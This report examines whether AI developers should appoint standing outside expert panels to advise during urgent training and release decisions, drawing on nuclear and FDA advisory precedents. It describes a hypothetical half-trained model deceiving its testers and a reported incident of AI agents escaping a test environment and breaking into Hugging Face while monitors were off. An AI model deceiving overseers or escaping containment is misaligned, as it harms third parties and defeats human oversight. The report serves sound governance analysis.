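# Standing panels of outside experts for urgent AI development decisions

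## What an outside expert panel is and what AI developers have now

AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, sometimes have to decide within days what to do about a model whose safety they cannot yet judge. For example, a model halfway through training might have given its overseers a false account of what it did in a few tests, and the researchers might disagree about why. A badly written test may have confused the model, or it may have learned to deceive, in which case more training could make the habit stronger or harder to see. The experiments that could distinguish these explanations would take a month, but the next stage of training is due to start in a week. Someone has to decide whether it goes ahead, and every idle day costs a great deal of money.

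That week is a critical window, a period of days or weeks in which a developer must decide whether to continue training, use or release a model on incomplete safety evidence. The example is invented, but developers do face such weeks. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that follows OpenAI's governance, reconstructed the timeline. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, and the break-in at Hugging Face came after that. The company had to decide twice whether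 to stop or continue while only partly understanding what its agents were doing.

One proposal for such moments is an outside panel, a standing group of experts whom the developer does not employ but has appointed in advance to review evidence and give advice. Appointing them in advance saves time. A company that starts looking for advisers on the day the odd test results come in must find people who understand the results, ask about conflicts of interest (financial, professional or personal ties that could bias an adviser's judgement) and agree on who may see which secrets. These steps take up most of the week it has to decide.

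Governments have used panels like this for decades. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviews the safety of nuclear reactors and reports its views to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power plants. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has advisory committees for drugs, vaccines and medical devices. The FDA typically asks them whether the evidence shows that a product is safe and works, but it can disagree with their answer. JASON is an independent group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology by writing studies on technical questions from its agencies. Many of its members have passed background checks and hold security clearances, which permit them to see classified information.

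All three panels advise a government, which has reason to want a frank answer about someone else's reactor or drug. A developer's panel would advise the company that built the model and hopes to sell it, so the older panels are useful but imperfect precedents.

### Testing, auditing, advising, deciding

Outsiders can help a developer in several ways, and a company that has arranged for one kind of help may still lack the others.

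Testing means finding out what a model can do and how it behaves. Developers do much of this themselves, and outside evaluators such as the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) check or extend the work. In the invented case, testers would reword the suspicious tasks, run them again and search the training records for other false reports. The evidence they produce may not settle the matter. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, said it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the test settings.

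An auditor examines the company instead of the model, checking whether staff followed the company's own safety rules and whether the monitoring systems were running. Not For Private Gain notes OpenAI's acknowledgment that, in the Hugging Face case, the monitors that read its models' written reasoning did not run on the evaluations in question. Testing the model would not have revealed this.

Advisers assess what the testers' and auditors' findings mean as a whole, how likely the worrying explanation is, and whether the company would do better to wait. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a similar process called "holistic review", in which outsiders trace the reasoning from the test results to the conclusion that a model is safe. They may work from a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The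 Forum adds that such reviews work best with enough time for thorough analysis and several rounds of exchange between reviewers and developer. A critical window allows little of either, which is a problem even for a well-run panel.

A company's management and, above it, the board of directors make the decisions. An outside panel, as this report uses the term, advises them. It may ask for more tests or advise management to stop, but management or the board gives the order. The Frontier Model Forum is firm that outside assessments complement a company's own governance and do not replace it.

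### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's closest equivalent to an outside panel, its Safety and Security Committee, has more power than a panel would. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. Together with the full board, it can delay a release until the company has dealt with its concerns.

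The committee's position changed in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls the company that builds the models, and the committee belongs to the Foundation's board. Fortune (2025), which carried an Associated Press interview with Kolter, reported that OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware regulators over the restructuring had made the role more important. According to Not For Private Gain, those agreements let the committee require safety measures, up to and including halting a release.

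The committee has used its powers at least a little. Kolter testified in the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that it had twice formally requested a delay. He said that on many other occasions its requests for more data had in practice delayed a model, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. Not For Private Gain quotes this testimony as encouraging, but notes that outsiders don't know when or why the delays happened.

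In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join the committee. He specializes in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and has since evaluated frontier models for the US government. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices.

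There is a fair case that this committee makes an outside panel unnecessary. Its members come from outside the company's staff, it is a standing body, at least two of its members know the technical field, and it can block a release, whereas a panel could only object to one.

But the committee depends on others for the information it needs to make decisions. Its members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff dedicated to helping them oversee the company. The group also could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes before the Hugging Face attack. The committee's best-documented power is to hold back a release. The agreements also give it oversight of model development, and Not For Private Gain describes an approval right over company actions "relating to safety and security", but OpenAI has not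 published how it interprets those words. It is therefore hard to say from outside whether the committee could stop a training run, as in the opening example.

Top decision-makers at AI developers get most of their advice from inside their companies. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for handling severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs. Management approves or rejects the recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. An outside panel would fit beside the Safety Advisory Group, or between management and the committee.

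### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a different kind of outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust holds a special class of shares with no economic value. According to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, a summary of a Fortune report, the shares let the Trust elect a growing number of the board's seven members, and eventually a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* reports that the existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic.

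The Trust also advises the company's leaders on major decisions that involve AI risks and effects on society, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* (October 2026). As described, it is a standing group of outsiders who advise on risk, so a reader could reasonably call it an outside panel already.

Two things count against this. The first is the trustees' backgrounds. They include Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, formerly chair of the US Federal Reserve; and, since October 2026, Christopher Stubbs, an experimental physicist at Harvard who is also a member of JASON. They may well be good people to choose directors, but none is known for interpreting ambiguous evidence of deception in a half-trained model. Stubbs has written on a related subject, the difficulty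 of reproducing research done with AI. The second is that a body can advise on major decisions without the company having to consult it about any particular one. The Trust's firm power is over who sits on the board, and because that power works over months and years, it would be poorly suited to a week-long emergency.

### Outside evaluators

Developers also let outsiders test their models, and these testers look at evidence about alignment. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4 launched, and that the outside work on GPT-5 covered scheming, deception and subversion of oversight.

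The financial arrangements vary. METR said in one of its reports that it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free use of their products. It acknowledged that this access and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Accenture, a consulting firm whose staff will work inside Anthropic with employee-like access, already has a separate business relationship to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies. NPR, which reported both cases, found no common standard for how evaluators and developers work together.

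Time is short even for testing. SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures models' knowledge of dangerous biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate a model called Astra before its release but got four. The voluntary standard that SecureBio follows says an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. So an outside panel that convenes in a critical window should expect to have less evidence than the testers would like.

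Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a developer for weeks or months, with access to internal systems, and who investigate rather than only advise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the company's first such arrangements in November 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed them but objected that none of the planned assessments would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

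### The White House Accord

The companies have promised more on auditing than in any other area, but it is also where they have shown the least so far. On September 29, 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Report's *AI firms to establish independent committees for safety oversight* (2026) lists the accord's main terms. Each company is to set up an independent committee "within or alongside" its board to oversee the auditors and the safety teams. External auditors and experts are to assess whether the company's controls work. The company is to run systems that monitor what its models can do in training and in use, and a specialised unit is to oversee the monitoring. The signatories also agreed to consult one another regularly on common standards.

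The steps are voluntary, NPR reported, although the document raises the possibility that they could later become law. The companies have begun to cite the accord when they bring in outsiders. For example, OpenAI said its embedded assessments support its commitments under it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

A committee "alongside" the board could work somewhat like an outside panel if a company filled it with technical experts and sent it evidence while a decision was still open. The reported terms don't require this. They assign the committees to oversee auditors and safety teams year-round, and include no rule on whom a company must consult before it resumes a training run.

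### Whether any developer must consult a panel

As of late November 2026, OpenAI appears not to have a standing panel of outside experts for urgent development decisions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, says that recommendations from external experts inform its written justification for accepting a model's risks "as available and appropriate". Not For Private Gain reports that the framework's section on outside experts says only that OpenAI "may" seek their input. OpenAI can therefore follow the framework without consulting them. It does have a standing council of outsiders on another subject, the *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025).

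In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) addressed an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a "Mission Advisory Council". They wrote that all three bodies hold oversight responsibility for safety, but the letter does not explain who sits on the Mission Advisory Council or when the company has to listen to it. If its members are outside experts and OpenAI must bring alignment evidence to them, OpenAI may already have an outside expert panel.

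Anthropic's Trust advises on major risk decisions, but Anthropic has no published duty to consult it on alignment evidence. The evidence on Google, Meta and xAI is more general. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of the safety rules that developers publish, concluded that most of them lack any mechanism for independent oversight of safety decisions. One of these three companies could be an exception. The comparison also predates the accord, whose committees may take a form that nobody has announced.

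## Deciding whether a panel is worth having

A developer considering an outside panel already has safety staff and a board, and may also let outside evaluators test its models. A panel takes time and gives more people access to secrets, so it is only worth having if it provides something these groups can't.

### What a panel could add

Panel members would have no stake in the launch. In the invented case of the half-trained model, the people who decide whether training continues have a schedule to keep, colleagues who spent months on the model and possibly shares in the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this a structural conflict of interest. A company tries to build the most capable model and ship it before its rivals, and at the same time it has to judge whether that model is too dangerous to ship. Deadlines put pressure on its safety teams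 to test less or to approve early. Close-knit teams are also prone to groupthink, in which people keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away together. Someone who missed the last six months of meetings is less likely to do this. (If the company pays its panel very well, the members may acquire a stake after all.)

How much a panel could add to the company's own knowledge depends on the question. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the example of biosecurity specialists, who can spot ways to misuse a biological application that AI researchers might overlook. It also mentions classified subjects, on which a developer may lack both data and expertise. But the company's own researchers probably know as much as anyone about whether a half-trained model is deceiving its testers. A panel could still help with that question if, for instance, a member had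 seen similar behaviour at another company. Brundage and colleagues make this point about auditors, who can notice patterns across several developers that no single developer sees.

There is some evidence that outsiders find real problems. Brundage and colleagues cite tests in which two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety issues that developers fixed before release. But these bodies tested the models directly, and a panel that only reads other people's results might find less.

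A panel could also help employees who think the company is about to make a mistake. A researcher with odd test results normally has to persuade managers who are trying to meet a deadline. Those managers will find the results harder to dismiss if they know a panel will ask about them. Brundage and colleagues draw a similar lesson from aviation, where safety reporting depends on structural independence and on protecting the people who report. The three OpenAI researchers who wrote an open letter did so only after they were dismissed, and a panel might give people like them a way to raise concerns earlier. A panel would have helped less at the start of the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI's own responders saw no need to stop and the panel would have had to be more worried than they were.

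The remaining benefit is credibility. Customers, insurers and governments can't check most of an AI company's safety claims because much of the evidence is confidential. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits would let them rely on someone who has seen the evidence, and that the company could later use an audit in court to show that it took reasonable care. A panel could do some of this, but only if outsiders learn at least the outline of its advice.

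### What others have proposed

Experts on AI safety and governance have long favoured outside scrutiny in general. In spring 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI developers, universities, think tanks and nonprofits to respond to 50 statements about good practice, and 51 replied (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks.) Of those who answered each question, 98% agreed that developers should commission outside audits of their models, 94% that outside scrutiny should increase as models become more capable, and 86.5% that outsiders should audit the companies' governance. Only 59% agreed that developers should let rival companies' researchers examine powerful models before release.

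None of the 50 statements proposed an outside advisory panel. The idea came up only when Schuett and colleagues asked what was missing, and one respondent suggested independent safety and ethics advisory boards to help with certain decisions. The high percentages also call for some caution, because about half the respondents worked at AI developers, and Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording made the statements easy to agree with. It is easier to support an audit, for example, without knowing how long it would take.

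*What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025) comes closest of the later proposals to an outside panel. Marius Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly pursue aims of their own. He asked what a developer should do if it expects AI to replace its top researchers by 2027 and won't accept more than three months' delay. One of his answers is to show outside experts the company's full safety plan under confidentiality agreements, because they have special expertise, different incentives and ways of thinking that don't fully match the staff's. He also thinks the outcome of AI development may depend on a few high-stakes decisions made quickly and under pressure. He doesn't ask the company to consult its experts when one of those decisions arises, only to have them review the plan beforehand. That review would still be useful preparation, since experts who already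 knew the plan would need less briefing if they were consulted urgently.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors with deep access to confidential information to check a company's safety claims and how it makes safety decisions. Some audits would follow a regular schedule, while a serious incident or a new release would trigger others. The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out significant deception by the company, though the top two levels are not yet feasible. An audit triggered by an incident might coincide with a panel's review. But an audit mainly checks claims and practices, so management could receive an accurate one and still not know whether to resume training.

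The Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for the developers, asks for less. It describes outsiders who confirm a company's own tests, try different methods or supply missing expertise, and it lets the company choose when and how deeply to involve them. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, went somewhat further. It committed the company to seek feedback from outside experts and to commission a review roughly once a year of whether it had followed its own procedures. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and a yearly review would have come too late for most urgent decisions anyway.

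*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2017) lists what a trustworthy project to build AGI would need, and does not include outside review. Yudkowsky wanted leaders and board members who understand the danger, information kept secret even from colleagues who don't need it, and a technical lead with almost unlimited influence inside the organisation. It seems to follow that a company which needs outsiders to tell it when to stop is the wrong company to build AGI. That may be true, but it gives little guidance about existing companies.

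None of these works proposes a standing panel for urgent decisions, so anyone arguing for one has to draw on arguments about audits and plan reviews. Some of the objections apply more strongly to a panel than to either of those.

### Delay and leaks

A panel may be too slow for urgent decisions. Its members have other jobs, and they must read the evidence, question the people who produced it and reach a view while the company goes on changing the model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Delay also does more harm when companies are racing each other. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. A company that lost five weeks to a review and a false alarm would lose almost a third of that time, while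 a rival without a panel would lose none. Waiting could also do direct harm in an emergency, such as when agents are breaking into another company's servers and someone has to shut them down within the hour.

The worry about emergencies is the easiest to answer, because the company can stop first and then ask the panel whether it is safe to start again. In the Hugging Face case, a standing panel would have had three days between the server crash and the restart of the evaluations to ask what had gone wrong. The worry about rivals is harder to answer. Brundage and colleagues concede that audits have the same problem, because if only some companies take part, the careful ones bear the burden and the public remains exposed to the rest.

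A panel makes a company's secrets harder to protect because more people know them. Yudkowsky argued that a secretive project which joins with a less secretive one becomes as leaky as its partner. He guessed that if the key ideas escaped from a careful project, someone else could build a dangerous version with a tenth of the labour. Panel members resemble the less secretive partner because they have employers and colleagues elsewhere. They would also need to see some of the company's most sensitive material, including how its safeguards fail. The Frontier Model Forum points out that such details could help people defeat the safeguards, and wants assessors to receive only the minimum they need.

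Companies already share secrets with outsiders under strict terms. Brundage and colleagues mention financial auditors, potential buyers of the company and penetration testers, who attack a company's computer systems at its request to find weaknesses. A panel would add only a handful of people to the employees who already know the same things. Its members would not normally need the model's code or its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In the invented case, they could do a lot with records of the suspicious tests and the researchers' rival explanations. This reply is weaker if the suspected cause lies in the training method, since that may be the secret the company values most.

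A company that finds the risk too high could instead use an internal audit team. Gomez and colleagues propose one that reports directly to the board and can carry out quick reviews at short notice. It would expose fewer secrets than an outside firm, but they acknowledge that its independence would be more open to doubt. If its members are employees, they also have a stake in the company's success, so the company would lose the main benefit of a panel.

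### Finding people who would see what the staff miss

There may not be enough qualified people to fill a panel. According to the Frontier Model Forum, few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and experts who can both draw out a model's full abilities and judge them with deep knowledge of a field remain scarce. Yudkowsky thought that people with only ordinary caution about AI might be unable to tell deep safety work from shallow work, and he named only himself and Paul Christiano as serious contenders at the deep kind. If he was right, a panel of distinguished scientists could confidently approve a disastrous plan. He made that count nine years ago, but many of the people who know the most about frontier models still work for the companies that build them, and a developer can't put its rivals' researchers on a panel without showing those rivals what it is doing.

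A panel is small, and half a dozen people might be enough. Its work also differs somewhat from testing. The Frontier Model Forum lists faults that reviewers find in safety arguments, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, citing only favourable results, or assuming that attackers will not try simple tricks. Someone who has spent a career on aircraft or reactor safety could catch many of these without knowing how to train a model. But at least two or three members would still have to understand the technical evidence, and if every developer set up a panel, they would all want the same few people. Christiano, for example, could hardly serve as an independent adviser to one of OpenAI's rivals now that he sits on OpenAI's committee.

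Well-qualified members may also share the staff's errors. AI safety is a small field whose researchers read the same papers and trust many of the same tests. If a popular test for deception doesn't work, it will mislead the panel as well as the staff. The panel then does harm, because management mistakes two favourable opinions for independent ones. The panel also depends on what the company shows it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that documents describe how safeguards should work, which may differ from how they work in practice. A panel that had only read a description of OpenAI's monitoring might not have known that the monitors weren't running in the Hugging Face case.

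Hobbhahn hopes for the opposite, that outside experts will think differently enough to notice what the staff miss. He gives no data for this, but for technical safeguards he suggests checking whether two monitors fail on the same cases before relying on both. A company could test its panel in the same way, by giving members old decisions whose outcomes they don't know and seeing whether they go wrong where the staff did. It could also pick some members from outside the field and let them question the testers directly. These steps should reduce the overlap in mistakes, though nobody knows by how much.

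### Who is responsible, and whether anyone listens

A panel may make it less clear who is making the decision. Managers may treat the panel's approval as permission, while the panel's members assume that the managers will make up their own minds. Employees may raise fewer doubts because they expect the panel to find any problem. After an accident, each group can blame the others.

The company can prevent much of this by naming one executive who makes the decision, signs it and records how the panel's advice affected it. Some companies already have to do something similar. Gomez and colleagues explain that developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must assign and document responsibility for assessing how they manage severe risks, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. A panel can fit into such a system without taking responsibility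 from anyone, at least on paper, though a nervous executive will probably still find it easier to sign a decision that six experts have endorsed.

A more cynical objection is that the company only wants the members' names. It chooses the experts, writes the questions and selects the evidence, then announces the panel and ignores its advice. The list of eminent scientists reassures lawmakers who might have demanded binding oversight. Brundage and colleagues similarly fear that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. They cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors who earn most of their money from a few large clients, and they note that AI evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. A panel would depend on a single company for everything, and the company might stop consulting members who objected too often.

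The panel's terms might answer this objection, but good intentions can't. The terms could require the company to consult the panel on certain decisions, bar it from removing members for unwelcome advice, and make it publish how often it asked for advice and how often it followed it. The company could also accept a comply-or-explain rule, under which it must either follow the advice or state in writing why it does not. Outsiders would then see fairly soon if the panel was decorative. If a company refuses all of these terms, outsiders should give it no credit for having a panel.

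### A worked illustration

Nobody has the numbers needed to decide whether a panel justifies its cost. The figures below are invented to illustrate which of those numbers matter most.

Suppose a developer plans to resume a training run. After the staff and the testers have finished, there is still a 10% chance that the plan is a serious mistake. The panel catches 40% of such mistakes but raises false alarms on 15% of sound plans. A review takes one week, and a false alarm adds four more.

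Every review costs its one week. Since 90% of plans are sound and 15% of those set off a four-week false alarm, false alarms add an average of 0.90 × 0.15 × 4 = 0.54 weeks. The expected cost is therefore 1.54 weeks. In return, the chance that the panel catches a serious mistake is 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04, or one review in 25. The review breaks even if the mistake would cost as much as 1.54 ÷ 0.04 = 38.5 weeks of delay. A company that would rather lose nine months than make this mistake should ask the panel. (The sum treats a correct warning as free. If the company also needs four weeks to act on each of those, the figure rises to 42.5.)

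The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Expected cost of a review (weeks) | Chance of preventing a mistake | Break-even cost of a mistake (weeks of delay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.54 | 4% | 38.5 |
| Panel shares the staff's blind spots and catches only 10% of mistakes | 1.54 | 1% | 154 |
| Panel catches 40%, but the company heeds half its warnings | 1.27 | 2% | 63.5 |
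| Review runs alongside other work and costs no time | 0.54 | 4% | 13.5 |
| Only 1% of plans are serious mistakes | 1.59 | 0.4% | 398.5 |

With these numbers, a panel that thinks like the staff is worth less than one whose warnings the company ignores half the time. Ignoring half the warnings means ignoring half the false alarms too, so the average delay they cause falls from 0.54 to 0.27 weeks, while shared blind spots don't reduce the delay at all. A developer should therefore worry at least as much about whom it appoints as about how firmly it promises to listen. The last row is a reason to keep the panel for decisions that are in real doubt. If the company sent it every routine plan, the panel would do a great many reviews and prevent very few mistakes.

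Nobody has measured how often developers' plans are serious mistakes, what share of those mistakes a panel would catch, how many false alarms it would raise, or how often a developer would act on its advice. The delays are easier to estimate, because older panels left some record of how long their reviews took and a company knows what an idle week costs. Under Hobbhahn's three-month limit, one review and one false alarm would use up five of a developer's roughly thirteen weeks.

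The estimated harm from a mistake also depends on whose losses are counted. When a developer's agents break into another company's systems, that company bears part of the damage. A developer that counts only its own losses might judge the mistake to be as bad as a 20-week delay and skip the review, even if the total harm to everyone were equivalent to a 200-week delay.

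## Fixing what the panel reviews and who can call it

A panel is best kept for decisions that are in real doubt, but a developer that sends only the plans it feels unsure about will leave out the ones it is wrongly sure about. The panel's remit, the document that defines what it reviews, has to allow for this. It specifies which decisions go to the panel, whether the company must wait for advice before acting, and who besides management can start a review.

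One way to define the panel's remit is to list in advance the decisions it reviews, such as every release of a model above a certain size. Management can't quietly skip a decision on the list, and employees can see when the panel should be involved. But whoever writes the list has to guess what will go wrong. A list drawn up in early 2026 might well have covered releases and missed the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test. Letting management refer whatever seems to need a second opinion is more flexible, but it fails when nobody in charge sees the problem, as at the start of the Hugging Face incident.

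A list of decisions for the panel to review only binds a company that is required to follow it. If consultation is optional, it is easiest to skip when a deadline is close, which is also when the company most needs advice from people who aren't working to that deadline. A company can accept a duty to consult the panel without agreeing to follow its advice.

If management alone can start a review, the panel hears nothing about the problems management has dismissed. The remit could give the same power to the board, to employees or to the panel's own members. Employees usually learn of problems first, but they may fear for their jobs. Panel members have less to fear, but they can't start a review of an incident they don't know about.

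The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has worked under several of these arrangements since the 1950s and is now losing some of its powers.

### How the reactor committee got a fixed list

The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, set up the committee's first version in 1947 under the physicist Edward Teller. Teller later said the committee was about as popular, and as necessary, as a traffic cop. In its early years the committee advised in private, and the Commission did not have to follow its advice.

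This arrangement broke down over a reactor in Michigan, according to *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*, a Columbia University study by Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve (2026). (Richard Meserve is a former chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so the study's good opinion of the committee is partly an insider's.) In January 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to build a reactor cooled by liquid sodium. The committee reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Congress about these doubts. The Commission refused to give Congress the report unless it stayed confidential, and it refused the governor of Michigan too. In August the Commission voted three to one, with Murray against, to issue a conditional construction permit.

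Congress responded in 1957 with a law that required the committee to review every application for a commercial power reactor and made the committee's reports public, except for classified passages. The committee also had to advise on the hazards of proposed and existing reactors and on proposed safety standards. The Commission had objected that publicity would make members less candid, and an insurance executive worried that it would discourage people from serving. Congressional staff replied that experts were unlikely to change their findings just because others would read them.

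After the law passed, the Commission had to consult the committee on a new reactor, but it could still reject the advice. People could also find out what the committee had advised without relying on someone like Murray to tell them.

### Who the committee answers to

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later took over the regulatory work. Five commissioners run it, and its engineers do the detailed safety reviews. According to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* page, the committee is independent of those engineers and reports directly to the commissioners, who also appoint its members. Its independence matters because its job is largely to check the engineers' work.

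The NRC's staff typically begin a review by drafting a safety evaluation. The committee then questions the staff and the applicant, mostly in public, and sends the commissioners a letter. If the letter recommends changes, the staff publish a reply saying what they will change or why they won't. The commissioners settle any remaining disagreement. Bowen and colleagues report that for fiscal year 2023, the committee counted about 85% of its recommendations as fully adopted or on track to be, and the rest as partly adopted. That rate is high, but a committee may stop recommending changes it has learned the staff won't accept.

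The letters put their conclusions first, in a numbered list. In *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the committee (ACRS) supported a large revision of the NRC's rules "at a high level". It also warned that the staff had changed so much so quickly that the new rules might contradict each other, and that removing detailed requirements could create new safety weaknesses. More specific points come later in the letter. For example, the committee asked whether applicants must calculate what happens when the nuclear reaction surges and the emergency shutdown fails, because in some very small reactors that could be far worse than losing the coolant.

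The members work part-time. The Federal Register's *Request for Qualified Candidates for Appointment to the Advisory Committee* asks for about 100 days a year, with pay for no more than 130, and terms generally last four years. In 2023 the committee's 12 members were supported by the equivalent of 23 full-time federal staff, who accounted for 73% of its $5.4 million budget. If a developer appointed six eminent people and gave them no staff, they would depend on the company to tell them what deserves attention.

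### Safety requirements the committee changed

In 1959 the committee reviewed a reactor at Piqua, Ohio, which used an unfamiliar organic coolant. It would not call the project free of undue danger to the public without a stronger containment, the structure that holds in radioactive material after an accident, and the applicant agreed to add one. In 1964 the committee raised the possibility of a control rod shooting out of the core of the Connecticut Yankee reactor, and manufacturers changed the design of large water-cooled reactors to prevent this.

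In 1966 the committee also reported that too little attention had gone into planning for accidents at plants in general. The regulations eventually set minimum requirements for emergency plans, preparedness and response.

More recent interventions have been smaller. Since 2000 the NRC has issued six early site permits, which approve a location before anyone applies to build there. Bowen and colleagues found that the committee recommended a change for only one of them. It wanted the staff to be more explicit about explosions from transport accidents on the Mississippi River near the Grand Gulf site, and the staff went back to the applicant for more analysis. That is a small benefit from six reviews, but nobody could have known in advance which of the six would need the change.

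### What the reviews cost in time

Bowen and colleagues estimate that the committee's reviews made up about 3 to 11% of the time it took to license a new reactor, counting each review from the staff's near-final safety evaluation to the committee's report.

| Type of approval since 2000 | Average time for the committee's report | Share of total licensing time |
|---|---|---|
| Early site permits (6) | 2.4 months | 5.3% |
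| Combined construction and operating licences (8) | 2.5 months | 2.9% |
| Construction permits (2) | 2.25 months | 11.3% |

These figures leave out the hours the NRC's staff and the applicants spent preparing for the committee, which nobody has published, and some committee meetings held before the period counted in the table. One project, South Texas, went through 22 subcommittee meetings. A recommendation can also add time afterwards. At Grand Gulf, the review and the staff's response to it took 16 to 24% of the total. But the staff needed months to finish their own report whether or not the committee had asked for anything. The committee's budget averages $183,000 to $245,000 per report, which also excludes the time of the people answering its questions.

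The percentages are small mainly because licensing is slow, with a combined licence taking 85 months on average. For an AI developer, the number of months matters more than the percentage, and two and a half months is far longer than any critical window.

The committee has found ways to go faster. The two construction permits in the table were for reactors of the same design, and the first report took 3.1 months while the second took 1.4. In the NRC's *Meeting with Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2026), a transcript of a session that June, Commissioner Douglas Weaver recalled that the committee's review used to come at the end, so all of it lengthened the process. The committee now starts earlier, once the NRC accepts an application, and works in parallel with the staff. Members settle single questions in a one-hour phone call instead of convening a subcommittee, and the chairman,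 Greg Halnon, offered special meetings of the full committee when the staff need them.

### Who weeds out the routine cases

The fixed list of 1957 soon became too long. The Atomic Energy Commission interpreted the law to cover both new permits and licences and changes to existing ones. By 1961 the committee was reading minor amendments, and applicants were giving the same presentation twice. Congressional staff complained that no technically qualified body was deciding which cases deserved the committee's time. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that the committee would review an amendment only if the Commission thought it advisable.

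William Kennedy, a lawyer for General Electric's nuclear division, had instead suggested that the committee decide for itself whether to review an application, and on which questions. He argued that the committee existed to check the staff, and he doubted it could do so if the staff chose what it saw. General Electric sold reactors and presumably wanted fewer reviews, yet its lawyer still wanted the committee to choose.

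The question came up again in the 1970s, when applications were piling up. Congress passed neither a 1974 bill that would have let the commissioners choose which applications the committee reviewed nor a 1975 bill that would have left the choice to the committee.

### The narrowing since May 2025

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on reforming the NRC. It directs the agency to cut the committee's personnel and functions to the minimum that the law requires (White House, 2025). It also requires reviews of permits and licences to focus on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy", but doesn't specify who decides which issues are novel.

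The committee lost its freedom to start its own reviews early on. In April 2025, the NRC stated on its page about the committee that it could review specific safety-related items on its own initiative. By March 2026, the NRC had removed that sentence. It now listed the committee's minimum functions as reviewing new reactors and proposed safety standards, and added that the Commission could refer other duties to the committee.

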